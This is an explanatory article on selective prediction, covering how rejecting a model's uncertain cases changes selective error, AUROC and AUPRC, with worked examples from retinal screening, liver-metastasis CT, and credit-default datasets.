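# Selective prediction: when rejecting uncertain cases improves a model's results, and when uncertainty stops tracking error

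## What selective prediction is and how it is judged

In selective prediction, a machine-learning model answers only the cases where its uncertainty is low enough and passes the rest to someone else, usually a human expert. It is called classification with a reject option in older papers, and referral or deferral in medical ones. It suits work where a mistake is worse than a delay. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives the examples of a borderline loan application that goes to a human analyst and an ambiguous tumour that goes to a radiologist.

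Eye screening is among the best-studied applications. From a photograph of the retina, a model estimates the probability that the patient has a disease such as diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes). If the estimate is too uncertain, the clinic refers the scan to an ophthalmologist. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, compared this to a junior doctor consulting a more experienced colleague about a difficult patient. Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested such systems on more than 242,000 photographs and three eye diseases.

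### The parts of the system

The classifier h takes a scan x and returns a label, "ill" or "healthy". It usually estimates a probability of disease p and returns "ill" if p is at least 0.5.

The uncertainty score, written u, is a number that comes with each prediction and puts the cases in order from most to least certain. The simplest version needs nothing beyond the probability itself:

u(x) = 1 − max(p, 1 − p)

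The uncertainty score is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one answer and 0.5 when it splits the probability evenly between two. Other scores measure how much the outputs vary when the model is run many times with small random changes. Many papers instead use a confidence score, which is high when uncertainty is low and so ranks the cases in reverse order.

A threshold τ then divides the cases. The system retains a case if u(x) ≤ τ and rejects it otherwise. Let g(x) be 1 for a retained case and 0 for a rejected one. On a test set of n cases, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, estimate the two basic quantities like this:

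coverage = Σ g(xᵢ) / n

selective error = Σ g(xᵢ) · [h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] / Σ g(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true label, and the square bracket equals 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Coverage is the share of cases the system keeps, and selective error is the error rate among them. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) gives a more general definition, called risk, which allows some mistakes to count more than others. A designer can fix the selective error and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize selective error.

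The rejection threshold τ determines who makes the final decision on a case, without changing the model's prediction. It is easily confused with the decision threshold, the 0.5 cutoff that separates "ill" from "healthy". Lowering the decision threshold also catches more disease, but it produces more false alarms. In *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, Mardhani (2026) could eliminate missed cases on one set of retinal photographs by lowering this threshold to 0.03, but the model then raised 928 false alarms and cleared only about a tenth of the healthy patients.

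### Six scans

A very small test set is enough to compute all the common measures by hand. Three of these six patients are ill.

| Scan | Patient | Probability of disease | Prediction | Uncertainty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ill | 0.95 | ill (right) | 0.05 |
| B | healthy | 0.85 | ill (wrong) | 0.15 |
| C | ill | 0.70 | ill (right) | 0.30 |
| D | ill | 0.40 | healthy (wrong) | 0.40 |
| E | healthy | 0.20 | healthy (right) | 0.20 |
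| F | healthy | 0.04 | healthy (right) | 0.04 |

At full coverage the model gets two of six scans wrong, an error rate of 33%. Rejecting scan D, the most uncertain, leaves one error in five, or 20%. The next most uncertain is C, which the model got right, so rejecting it raises the selective error to one in four. Rejecting E, also correct, raises it to one in three. The selective error falls to zero when the system rejects B as well, but by then it answers for only two of the six patients.

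A plot of selective error against coverage, like this one, is called a risk–coverage curve. Its awkward shape here comes from scan B, a wrong prediction with a low uncertainty score, which is called a confident error. A single confident error dominates the curve when there are only six cases, but with thousands it would take many.

Selective error is an average over all the cases a system retains, so it can hide a high error rate among the least certain of them. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 36 of the 900 most certain ones wrong, along with 30 of the remaining 100. At full coverage the selective error is 6.6%, but the local error rate, meaning the error rate among cases at one level of uncertainty, is 30% for the 100 least certain scans. The local rate is what matters to a clinic deciding whether to let the model answer those cases.

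### AUROC and AUPRC

Error rates depend on where the decision threshold sits. To judge a model without fixing one, researchers look at how well its probabilities order the patients. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of ill patients the model catches against the share of healthy patients it wrongly flags, for every possible decision threshold. The area has a simpler reading, which Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, set out. Take every pair of one ill and one healthy patient, and count the pairs in which the ill patient has the higher probability:

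AUROC = correctly ordered pairs / (number of positives × number of negatives)

Three of the six scans come from ill patients (positives) and three from healthy ones (negatives), so there are nine pairs of one positive and one negative. Scan A scores above B, E and F, which gives three correct pairs. Scans C and D each score above E and F but below B, which gives four more. Seven of the nine pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.78. A perfect ordering has an AUROC of 1, and an ordering with no information about the disease has an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

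AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, starts from a different pair of questions. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are really ill. Recall is the share of ill patients whom the model flags. To trace the curve, go down the list from the highest probability to the lowest and flag one more patient at each step:

| Flagged so far | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/1 | 1/3 |
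| A, B | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| A, B, C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| A, B, C, D | 3/4 | 3/3 |
| A to E | 3/5 | 3/3 |
| A to F | 3/6 | 3/3 |

Average precision is the common estimate of the area. It sums the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall. *Predicting breast cancer risk using interacting genetic and demographic factors* gives the full formula. Recall increases only at A, C and D, by a third each time, so the average precision is (1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 3, or 0.81.

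The AUPRC of 0.81 and the AUROC of 0.78 are on different scales. A random ordering has an AUROC of 0.5 on any data, but its AUPRC equals the share of positives, as *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* explains. The random AUPRC is 0.5 here only because half the patients are ill. With one ill patient for every ten healthy ones, it would be 0.09.

### Two uses of AUROC

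Papers on selective prediction use AUROC to compare two different pairs of groups, sometimes on the same page. The use just described compares ill patients with healthy ones by their predicted probability of disease. The other gives the probability that a wrong prediction has a higher uncertainty score than a right one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes this equivalently as the probability that a correct prediction has the higher certainty. A clear name for this second use is error-detection AUROC, and *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) uses the term "failure detection AUROC".

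Of the predictions on the six scans, B and D are wrong and A, C, E and F are right, which gives eight pairs of one wrong and one right prediction. D is more uncertain than all four right predictions. B is more uncertain than A and F but less uncertain than C and E. The wrong prediction is therefore the more uncertain one in six of the eight pairs, so the error-detection AUROC is 0.75. This is close to the disease AUROC of 0.78 only by coincidence, because the two AUROCs compare different pairs of scans using different scores.

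A published AUROC that rises as more cases are rejected is normally the disease AUROC, recomputed on the retained cases. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (Pugnana and Ruggieri, 2022) defines it as the same count of ordered pairs, restricted to pairs in which the system retains both patients. Leibig and colleagues found that it rose from 0.889 on all scans to 0.918 when they referred the most uncertain 30%. Such a rise suggests that the uncertainty score is useful, but it does not measure how well the score finds errors.

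In real models, the ranking of errors can improve while discrimination gets worse. Jebeli and colleagues used RETFound-Green, a model pretrained on retinal photographs, to detect age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. They averaged its predictions over 20 altered copies of each photograph and used the spread between copies as the uncertainty score. The disease AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.810, but the share of photographs the system could retain at 5% selective error rose to 39.3%, from 0.3% with the simple score 1 − max(p, 1 − p). They conclude that discrimination and the ranking of errors are distinct aspects of reliability.

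The conclusion is sound, but this comparison probably overstates the benefit of the new uncertainty score. Averaging changed the predictions as well as the score, and a model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower risk–coverage curve even if it is no better at detecting them. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes this confounder for ensembles of models. The average squared error of the probabilities fell from 0.172 to 0.118, so some of the gain may come from better predictions.

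### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 30% of the patients to whom it gives a probability of 0.3 turn out to be ill. AUROC cannot detect poor calibration because it depends only on the order of the probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model for ovarian cancer. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 does not change AUROC or AUPRC, but a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

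A milder error is more typical. Suppose a model gives three groups of 100 patients disease probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and that 70, 40 and 10 patients in those groups, respectively, are ill. Every probability is 0.2 too high, but the order is right because the groups with higher probabilities contain more disease. Subtracting 0.2 from each probability would correct the calibration without changing the disease AUROC.

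But the correction would change which patients the system retains. Before it, the 0.9 group looks the most certain, with an uncertainty score of 0.1, yet the model calls all of these patients ill and is wrong about 30 of them. After it, the bottom group is the most certain, now at 0.1, and the model is wrong about only 10 of them. So a model can rank patients well by how likely they are to be ill and still rank its predictions poorly by certainty.

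Most recalibration in practice is gentler than this. Temperature scaling, the most common method, multiplies the log-odds of every prediction by the same factor, which moves all probabilities towards 0.5 or away from it. With two classes, no patient's probability crosses 0.5, and the ranking of predictions by certainty stays the same. Mardhani applied it to a retinopathy model and cut the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.0348 to 0.0186. The AUROC stayed at 0.9580, and the model made the same 44 mistakes. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue more generally that recalibration that only rescales confidence rarely changes the order of the cases, so it does little for selective prediction.

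### Where uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty comes from noise in the data, such as a clouded lens or a lesion too faint to tell from healthy tissue, and more training on the same kind of photograph will not remove it. The rest comes from limited training data, such as too few photographs from a particular camera or group of patients, and better data can reduce it.

Errors can also occur without raising the uncertainty score. Systematic bias is error in a consistent direction that a model learns from its data or labels, and the uncertainty score does not reflect it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, and it may make both the predictions and the uncertainty score less reliable.

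### Origins

Selective prediction is older than modern machine learning. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters and had a "rejection channel" for characters made ambiguous by worn print or noise in the device. One criterion for a good machine was the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave an optimum rejection rule, which depends on how harmful an error is relative to a rejection, and a general relation between the error and rejection rates. These results assume that the designer knows the underlying probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) studied the trade-off between risk and coverage, asking what a system can guarantee when it has only a finite sample of labelled examples. They worked on the noise-free case, in which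 some candidate classifier is perfect. If there are finitely many candidates, a system can avoid all errors by rejecting every case on which the candidates that fit the sample disagree, and it still accepts a guaranteed share of cases once the sample is large enough. For linear classifiers, of which there are infinitely many, they constructed a distribution on which guaranteeing zero error requires rejecting every case.

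A clinic with a trained network and a few thousand labelled scans has no such guarantee, and it doesn't know how good its uncertainty score is. It needs to find out when rejecting the uncertain cases improves results on the rest, and at what coverage and why uncertainty stops tracking error.

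## Why AUROC usually rises on the retained cases, and when it falls

AUROC usually rises on the retained cases because the cases a model is least sure of tend to be in the middle of its ranking, where most of its ranking mistakes are. A ranking mistake is a pair in which a healthy patient scores above an ill one. A reasonably good model makes few mistakes involving two extreme scores, such as a healthy patient at 0.95 and an ill one at 0.05, so in most wrong pairs at least one patient has a middling score. Rejecting the middle cases removes most of these pairs. It also removes many correct pairs, but a smaller share of them.

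AUROC does not always rise on the retained cases. When few patients are ill, the most uncertain cases are often at the top of the model's ranking instead of the middle, and rejecting them can lower AUROC substantially.

### What each patient contributes

Each ill patient scores higher than some share of the healthy patients, and AUROC is the average of these shares. Rejecting an ill patient therefore raises AUROC exactly when that patient's share is below the current AUROC, just as a class's average mark rises when a below-average pupil leaves. The same rule applies to rejecting a healthy patient, using the share of ill patients who score higher.

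The six scans from the introduction had an AUROC of 0.78. The most uncertain scan, D, is from an ill patient and has a predicted probability of 0.40. It scores higher than two of the three healthy patients' scans, a share of 0.67. This is below 0.78, so rejecting D raises AUROC, to 0.83. The next most uncertain scan, C, is also from an ill patient and scores higher than two of the three healthy patients' scans. Rejecting C as well leaves A as the only scan from an ill patient. A scores higher than all three healthy patients' scans, so AUROC rises to 1.

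The selective error is still 25% at this point, because the four retained cases include scan B, from a healthy patient whom the model calls ill with a score of 0.85. B no longer lowers AUROC, because the only ill patient left scores higher, at 0.95. So a system can have a perfect AUROC on its retained cases and still get a quarter of them wrong.

### An exact example

We can calculate AUROC and selective error at every coverage for one idealized model. Suppose its predicted probabilities of illness are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and are perfectly calibrated, so that a share p of the patients with probability p are ill. Half of all patients are then ill. Predictions are most uncertain near 0.5, so a system with coverage c retains a lower block of scores from 0 to a and an upper block from 1 − a to 1, where a = c/2.

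The selective error takes one step. The model calls everyone in the lower block healthy and is wrong about a patient with probability p. In that block p averages a/2. The upper block is a mirror image with the same error rate, so

selective error = a/2 = c/4

Across all patients, the scores of the ill have density 2p and the scores of the healthy have density 2(1 − p). R-bloggers' *0.83 is a Special AUC* uses these densities to derive an AUROC of 5/6 at full coverage, and the same approach works at any coverage.

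Of all the ill patients, a share a² falls in the lower block and a share 2a − a² in the upper one, which makes 2a together. A retained ill patient is therefore in the lower block with probability a/2 and in the upper block with probability 1 − a/2. For a retained healthy patient the two probabilities change places. That gives four kinds of pair:

| Ill patient | Healthy patient | Share of retained pairs | In the right order |
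|---|---|---|---|
| upper block | lower block | (1 − a/2)² | always |
| lower block | upper block | (a/2)² | never |
| lower block | lower block | (a/2)(1 − a/2) | with probability q |
| upper block | upper block | (a/2)(1 − a/2) | with probability q |

To find q, take an ill patient in the lower block with score p, and multiply the density of such patients by the share of the block's healthy patients who score below p:

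q = ∫₀ᵃ (2p/a²) · (p − p²/2)/(a − a²/2) dp = (2/3 − a/4)/(1 − a/2)

By symmetry q is the same in the upper block. Adding up the pairs in the right order gives

AUROC = (1 − a/2)² + a(1 − a/2)q = 1 − a/3 = 1 − c/6

A similar integral over the rejected middle gives an AUROC of 1/2 + (1 − c)/3 there.

| Coverage | AUROC, retained | AUROC, rejected | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.833 | – | 25% |
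| 0.8 | 0.867 | 0.567 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.917 | 0.667 | 12.5% |
| 0.2 | 0.967 | 0.767 | 5% |

By the formula, a system with coverage c keeps a share c² of all pairs but only c³ of the wrong ones. At half coverage, it drops 87.5% of the wrong pairs and 72.5% of the correct ones.

### The retained cases are easier

The overall AUROC in this example rises from 0.83 at full coverage to 0.97 at 20% coverage, but the model has not improved. Each patient's predicted probability stays the same, and only the set of patients included in the average changes. The model's ordering within each block even gets slightly worse, with q falling from 0.72 to 0.68. The overall AUROC rises because, at 20% coverage, 90% of the pairs consist of an ill patient with a probability near 1 and a healthy patient with a probability near 0.

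AUROC depends on how risk scores are distributed, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. *Risk prediction for individual patients* (van Dalen, 2026) shows this in a simulation that gave 100,000 imaginary people perfectly calibrated scores and varied only the distribution. AUROC was 0.67 when the scores formed a bell curve around the middle, 0.83 when they were spread evenly, and 0.93 when they were concentrated near 0 and 1. Rejecting the middle of an even spread leaves the scores concentrated toward the ends, so AUROC rises.

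Medical researchers call this dependence on who is tested the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, define it as the variation in a test's performance between settings and groups of patients. *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests* deliberately produced the effect to illustrate how selecting clear-cut cases distorts the results of an evaluation of antibody tests. It removed the 241 people whose result on a reference test was neither clearly negative nor clearly positive, then recalculated the tests' accuracy on the 615 clear-cut cases.

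Leaving doubtful cases out of the evaluation of an ordinary test is a mistake, because doctors will use the test on everyone. In selective prediction it is legitimate, provided the system also passes those cases on in actual use. But an AUROC of 0.92 at half coverage describes only half the patients, so it is not comparable with another model's 0.88 on all of them. Even two models at the same coverage may retain different patients, and one may have kept an easier set.

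The retained cases may also belong mostly to one class. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a different resolution from its training images. Accuracy rose from 0.683 on all images to 0.852 on the most certain quarter. Most of the gain came from normal images, where the share classified correctly rose from 0.845 to 0.985. The share of abnormal images detected rose only from 0.461 to 0.611, so the model still missed nearly four in ten of the abnormal images retained. The authors conclude that the system can pick out confident normal cases, and that experts must read the rest, which include most of the abnormalities.

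### Liver metastases

Because the retained cases are a selection, it helps to see results for the rejected cases too. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* (Mali, Salahuddin and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its model estimates from a CT scan whether bowel cancer has spread to the liver. The researchers had data on 2,437 patients from four European hospitals and set aside 733 for testing. They trained the model five times on different parts of the remaining data, then used the average of the five probabilities as the prediction and their variance as the uncertainty score. A patient therefore counts as uncertain when the five probabilities vary widely, even if their average is not near 0.5.

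Balanced accuracy, their other measure, is the average of the share of ill patients and the share of healthy patients that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Patients with other liver lesions count as healthy here.

| Patients | AUROC (95% interval) | Balanced accuracy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.89 (0.86–0.91) | 0.82 (0.78–0.84) |
| Retained: most certain 80% | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
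| Rejected: least certain 20% | 0.74 (0.64–0.80) | 0.51 (0.50–0.53) |

The uncertainty score clearly separated easy patients from hard ones, with the intervals for retained and rejected patients far apart on both measures. The gain over using the model on everyone is much less certain. Mali and colleagues call it noticeable, but AUROC rose by 0.01, and the intervals for retained patients and all patients almost coincide.

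AUROC can be much higher on retained patients than on rejected ones even when rejection raises it only slightly, because it is calculated over pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. If both groups contain the same share of ill patients, only 4% of pairs consist of two rejected patients, so a poor AUROC among them hardly affects the total. Another 32% of pairs join a retained patient with a rejected one. The model must have ordered those pairs about as well as the rest for the overall AUROC to be 0.89.

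On the rejected patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.74 but a balanced accuracy of 0.51, so it could still rank them to some extent, though its yes-or-no answers were no better than guesses. The narrow interval around the balanced accuracy, 0.50 to 0.53, probably means that nearly all of these patients' predicted probabilities fell on the same side of the 0.43 decision threshold. The model should not give yes-or-no answers for these patients, but its probabilities might still help a hospital decide whose scan a radiologist reads first.

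An earlier, much smaller study found a similar pattern. Dohopolski, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty estimations methods for a deep learning model*, compared several uncertainty scores while predicting which of 271 patients with head and neck cancer would need a feeding tube during radiotherapy. In the test data, AUROC was about 0.7 overall, higher among patients with more certain predictions and lower among those with less certain ones. Positives made up 37% to 45% of the certain groups, close to the 42% among all patients, so the rise did not come from discarding one class. But on the data used to choose thresholds, improving AUROC by 10% meant answering for only 30% to 40% of patients.

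### Which cases to reject

Rejecting the most uncertain cases is not always the best way to raise AUROC. The averaging rule above identifies the right cases to reject, but using it requires knowing which patients are ill. Pugnana and Ruggieri worked out conditions under which rejecting a case is guaranteed to raise AUROC even if its class is unknown.

Start from full coverage with n cases, of which n⁺ are positive and a share p⁻ is negative, and write A for the AUROC. Rejecting a positive raises AUROC if

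(cases scoring no higher than it, itself included) / n ≤ A · p⁻

and rejecting a negative raises AUROC if

(positives scoring above it) / n⁺ ≤ A − 1/n⁺

A positive that meets its condition scores above fewer negatives than the average positive does, and a negative that meets its condition scores below fewer positives than the average negative does. The condition for positives is stricter than necessary because it counts every case that scores below the positive, although only the negatives matter.

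Together the conditions define a band of scores. Ignoring the small correction 1/n⁺, the lower edge is the score that a share A of the positives exceed, and the upper edge is the score that a share A · p⁻ of all cases fall below. Rejecting any case between the edges raises AUROC, whatever its class. Outside the band, the effect depends on the class. At the bottom of the ranking, for example, rejecting an ill patient raises AUROC and rejecting a healthy one lowers it.

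The edges of the band don't depend on 0.5. Halving every probability changes neither the order of the patients nor which of them fall inside the band. But the highest-ranked patients then become the ones nearest 0.5, so a system that rejects the least confident predictions will reject them first.

In the evenly spread example, the two approaches agree. If we count only the negatives below each positive, the band in which any rejection helps runs from 0.41 to 0.59, centred on 0.5. The stricter published condition puts the upper edge at 0.42, so it covers only a small part of this band.

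The sliver matters because Pugnana and Ruggieri use the band mainly to decide where to centre the rejections. Their algorithm, AUCROSS, estimates the band's two edges from scores on held-out parts of the training data and finds the midpoint between them in the ranking. It then rejects as many cases around that point as the target coverage requires. They note that this centre may not be the best one. To measure the loss, they compared their results with those from an ideal band, chosen using the test set's true labels. In most of their tests the AUROC was within 0.005 of the ideal, and the largest gap was 0.019.

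### Rare positives

The two approaches come apart when positives are rare. Change the exact example so that the calibrated probabilities run evenly from 0 to 0.2. One case in ten is now positive, and no probability comes anywhere near 0.5. The band in which any rejection helps runs from about 0.11 to 0.13. The most uncertain cases, however, are those at 0.2. Here is what happens at half coverage when the system rejects the most uncertain cases, and when it rejects the middle half of the ranking instead:

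| Rejected scores | AUROC, retained | Selective error | Positives among retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.685 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 (most uncertain) | 0.675 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 to 0.15 (middle of the ranking) | 0.731 | 10% | 10% |

The model calls every case negative, so its selective error is the share of positives among the cases it retains. Rejecting the most uncertain cases halves that error but slightly lowers AUROC, while rejecting the cases with middling scores raises AUROC but doesn't reduce the error. The probabilities are perfectly calibrated under both rules, so the conflict comes from the goals of lowering error and raising AUROC.

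The fall in AUROC is small here because the scores are spread evenly. In real data with rare positives, most scores are near zero, with a thin tail of higher scores that contains the positives that are easiest to recognize. A system that rejects by confidence removes this tail first, and the remaining positives are those the model scores like negatives.

### Nine datasets

Pugnana and Ruggieri tested both approaches on nine datasets, most of them about credit. They used a standard decision-tree model for the tabular datasets and a neural network for the two image datasets. The figures below show AUROC on the retained cases at target coverages of 99% and 75%. The CSDS datasets record loan defaults, and the task in CIFAR-10-cat is to identify whether a small picture shows a cat.

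| Dataset | What the model predicts | Positives | Rejecting by confidence | Band chosen for AUROC (AUCROSS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | income above $50,000 | 24.6% | 0.928 → 0.958 | 0.929 → 0.963 |
| LendingClub | repayment of online loans | 22.5% | 0.984 → 0.990 | 0.983 → 0.992 |
| GiveMe | financial distress within two years | 6.7% | 0.861 → 0.738 | 0.868 → 0.904 |
| UCICredit | credit card default | 22.1% | 0.772 → 0.695 | 0.772 → 0.809 |
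| CSDS1 | loan default | 14.4% | 0.675 → 0.613 | 0.686 → 0.706 |
| CSDS2 | loan default | 1.8% | 0.585 → 0.536 | 0.616 → 0.635 |
| CSDS3 | loan default | 25.3% | 0.850 → 0.858 | 0.851 → 0.887 |
| CatsVsDogs | cat or dog | 50.0% | 0.985 → 0.983 | 0.984 → 0.987 |
| CIFAR-10-cat | cat or not | 10.0% | 0.915 → 0.905 | 0.890 → 0.870 |

Rejection by confidence raised AUROC on only three of the nine datasets. AUCROSS, which chooses the rejection band for AUROC, raised it on eight. The exception was CIFAR-10-cat, where AUCROSS also retained 94.5% of the pictures instead of the target 75%. A simpler version, which estimates the band from a separate validation set, kept to the target on that dataset and raised AUROC from 0.909 to 0.921.

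The mechanism is clearest on GiveMe, where the upper edge of the band chosen for AUROC lies at about the 81st percentile of the scores. If the model is calibrated, the predicted probability at that point cannot be above 0.35, because otherwise the top 19% of borrowers would contain more positives than the whole dataset. So the cases worth rejecting for AUROC have probabilities well below 0.5. Rejection by confidence instead removed borrowers at the top of the ranking, and the share of positives among the retained borrowers fell from 6.3% to 2.1%. These figures imply that it rejected about three quarters of the borrowers who got into distress, but only a quarter of all borrowers. With the band chosen for AUROC, the share of positives stayed at about 6.7%.

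The result was the opposite for accuracy. On GiveMe, accuracy rose from 0.942 to 0.980 under rejection by confidence, but only from 0.938 to 0.939 with the band. The 0.980 is barely better than the 0.979 that a rule predicting "no distress" for everyone would score, since only 2.1% of the retained cases were positive.

Whether the fall in AUROC matters depends on how the lender uses the model. If staff review every rejected application, a system that sends them most of the risky borrowers and clears a group with 2% in distress may suit the lender. If the lender uses the scores to set interest rates for the retained borrowers, it needs to rank them well, and rejecting by confidence has made that ranking worse. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) repeats Pugnana and Ruggieri's warning that a method can improve the error rate and still fail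 on a ranking measure. AUPRC is harder still to interpret, because it changes with the share of positives even when the ranking does not.

The change in AUROC probably depends on the strength of the model as well as on how rare positives are. UCICredit has 22% positives, about as many as LendingClub, but its AUROC still fell from 0.772 to 0.695. The LendingClub model, which started at 0.984, must give many positives a probability close to 1, so they stay at the top of the ranking when the system rejects cases near 0.5. A weak model seldom gives any case a probability much above 0.5 unless positives are common, so the cases it is most uncertain about are again the ones it scores highest. This explanation fits the three datasets where AUROC rose, since in all of them more than a fifth of cases were positive and the model started at 0.85 or better, but nine datasets are too few to establish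 a rule. On data from another country, AUROC can fall for a different reason, because the model's ranking no longer holds.

Before deploying a system, a designer can check for the problem by tracking the share of positives among the retained cases as coverage falls. If that share drops steeply, the system is probably rejecting the cases it ranks highest.

One remedy is to reject the same fraction of each predicted class. Castro, da Silva and Silva (2025), in *Efficient Methods for Selective Classification under Balanced Error Rate*, tested this and other rules that account for class shares. They measured the balanced error rate (1 minus balanced accuracy), which gives rare and common classes equal weight. On artificial data with 10% positives and known true probabilities, all of these rules did better than rejection by confidence.

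On images of lymph node tissue, with one tumour image for every nine others, rejecting equally from each predicted class gave the best results at low coverage, while the other rules did worse as coverage fell. Part of the new rules' advantage over rejection by confidence comes from lowering the decision threshold for the rare class, which reduces the balanced error even when the system rejects no cases.

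## Reading AUPRC when the share of positives changes

Rejecting uncertain cases usually changes the share of positives among the cases that remain, and AUPRC changes with that share.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, and rejects the 500 it is least certain about. When few patients are ill, the model tends to reject most of the ill ones. If 20 ill patients remain among the 500 it keeps, the share of positives falls from 10% to 4%, and the AUPRC of a random ordering falls with it, from 0.10 to 0.04. An AUPRC of 0.30 would then be 3 times the random value before rejection and 7.5 times the random value after it.

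A random ordering has an AUPRC equal to the share of positives because it flags both classes at the same rate. When it has flagged half of the ill patients, it has also flagged half of the healthy ones, so its precision equals the share of positives at every recall. *When Does Synthetic Data Augmentation Improve Score-Based Imbalanced Classification?* (2026) uses this to write AUPRC minus the share of positives as the model's advantage in precision over a random ordering, averaged over all levels of recall.

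### The same ranking with a different class mix

To see the effect of the class mix alone, take a model whose false-positive rate is the cube of its recall. When it catches half of the ill patients, for instance, it flags one in eight of the healthy ones. Its AUROC is 0.75 for any share of positives. With s for the share of positives and r for recall,

precision = s·r / (s·r + (1 − s)·r³)

and integrating over recall gives

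AUPRC = arctan(√c) / √c, where c = (1 − s)/s

Suppose rejection changes the share of patients who are ill but not how the model ranks ill patients against healthy ones. Real rejection changes both, as the previous section showed, but this assumption isolates the effect of the share on AUPRC.

| | All 1,000 patients | 500 retained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positives | 10% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
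| AUPRC | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| AUPRC / share | 4.2 | 7.0 |
| (AUPRC − share) / (1 − share) | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| AUPRC reweighted to 10% positives | 0.42 | 0.42 |

AUPRC falls by a third even though the ranking is the same. A paper that reports AUPRC on retained cases should therefore also report the share of positives among those cases, so that readers can at least see what a random ordering would have scored.

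The rescaled version, (AUPRC − share)/(1 − share), is 0 for a random ordering and 1 for a perfect one. It shows whether a model beats chance, but it still depends on the class mix. In this example, rejection lowers it from 0.35 to 0.25 but raises AUPRC divided by the share from 4.2 to 7.0. Whether rejection seems to have helped or hurt therefore depends on the choice of correction.

### Reweighting to the original mix

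Reweighting does remove the effect in this example. Siblini, Frry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, count each false positive (FP) with a weight w, chosen so that precision takes the value it would have at a reference share of positives s₀. TP is the number of true positives:

reweighted precision = TP / (TP + w·FP), where w = s(1 − s₀) / (s₀(1 − s))

Setting w to 0.375 returns the share of positives from 4% to 10%. At the threshold that catches half of the ill patients, the model flags 10 ill and 60 healthy patients among the 500 retained, so its precision is 14%. Multiplying the 60 false alarms by w reduces them to 22.5 and raises the precision to 31%, the same as on all 1,000 patients.

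Siblini and colleagues developed the method to monitor fraud detection. In one system, AUPRC and the share of fraudulent transactions had both fallen over time, so it was unclear from AUPRC alone whether the model had got worse. In simulated data, they lowered the share of positives from 50% to 0.1% while keeping the distribution within each class the same. Ordinary AUPRC dropped steeply, but the reweighted version hardly changed.

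The reference share of positives should be close to the original share. On four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, Siblini and colleagues found that AUPRC reweighted to an even split of positives and negatives ranked models more like AUROC than like ordinary AUPRC. For selective prediction, the natural reference is the share of positives among all cases before rejection.

Reweighting restores the original share of ill patients, but the rejected patients are still missing, so the retained ones may be easier to classify than the full group. For planning staff time, the unweighted precision of 14% is the right figure, because staff who follow up the 70 flagged patients will find 10 who are ill.

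Another correction replaces precision with precision gain, (precision − s)/((1 − s)·precision), and transforms recall in the same way. Siblini and colleagues found precision gain hardly usable when positives are very rare, because nearly all its values are then close to 1. The area under the resulting curve is also often ill-defined in small samples with few positives, according to *meval* (2025), which describes a toolbox for evaluating models. Rejection can easily leave such a sample.

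### When AUPRC is the right measure

Many researchers use AUPRC because they believe it is better than AUROC when positives are rare. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim, 167 of them without a citation. They argue that the claim is wrong, and that the two measures differ mainly in which mistakes they count most. Setting the decision threshold at each positive's score in turn and averaging over the positives,

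AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − s) · average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

AUPRC gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking because few cases are flagged when the threshold is high. Swapping a negative case with the positive case just below it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPRC more near the top.

When positives are rare, rejecting low-confidence cases can lower AUPRC both by reducing the share of positives among the remaining cases and by removing the highest-ranked cases, which AUPRC weights most.

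McDermott and colleagues recommend AUPRC when false positives are expensive and only the top of the list matters, such as when choosing molecules for laboratory tests. They recommend AUROC for early cancer screening, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm. They also warn that selecting models by AUPRC can favour patient groups where the disease is more common. In a simulation with one group at 5% positives and another at 1%, improving the overall AUPRC step by step sometimes made the ranking worse within the 1% group.

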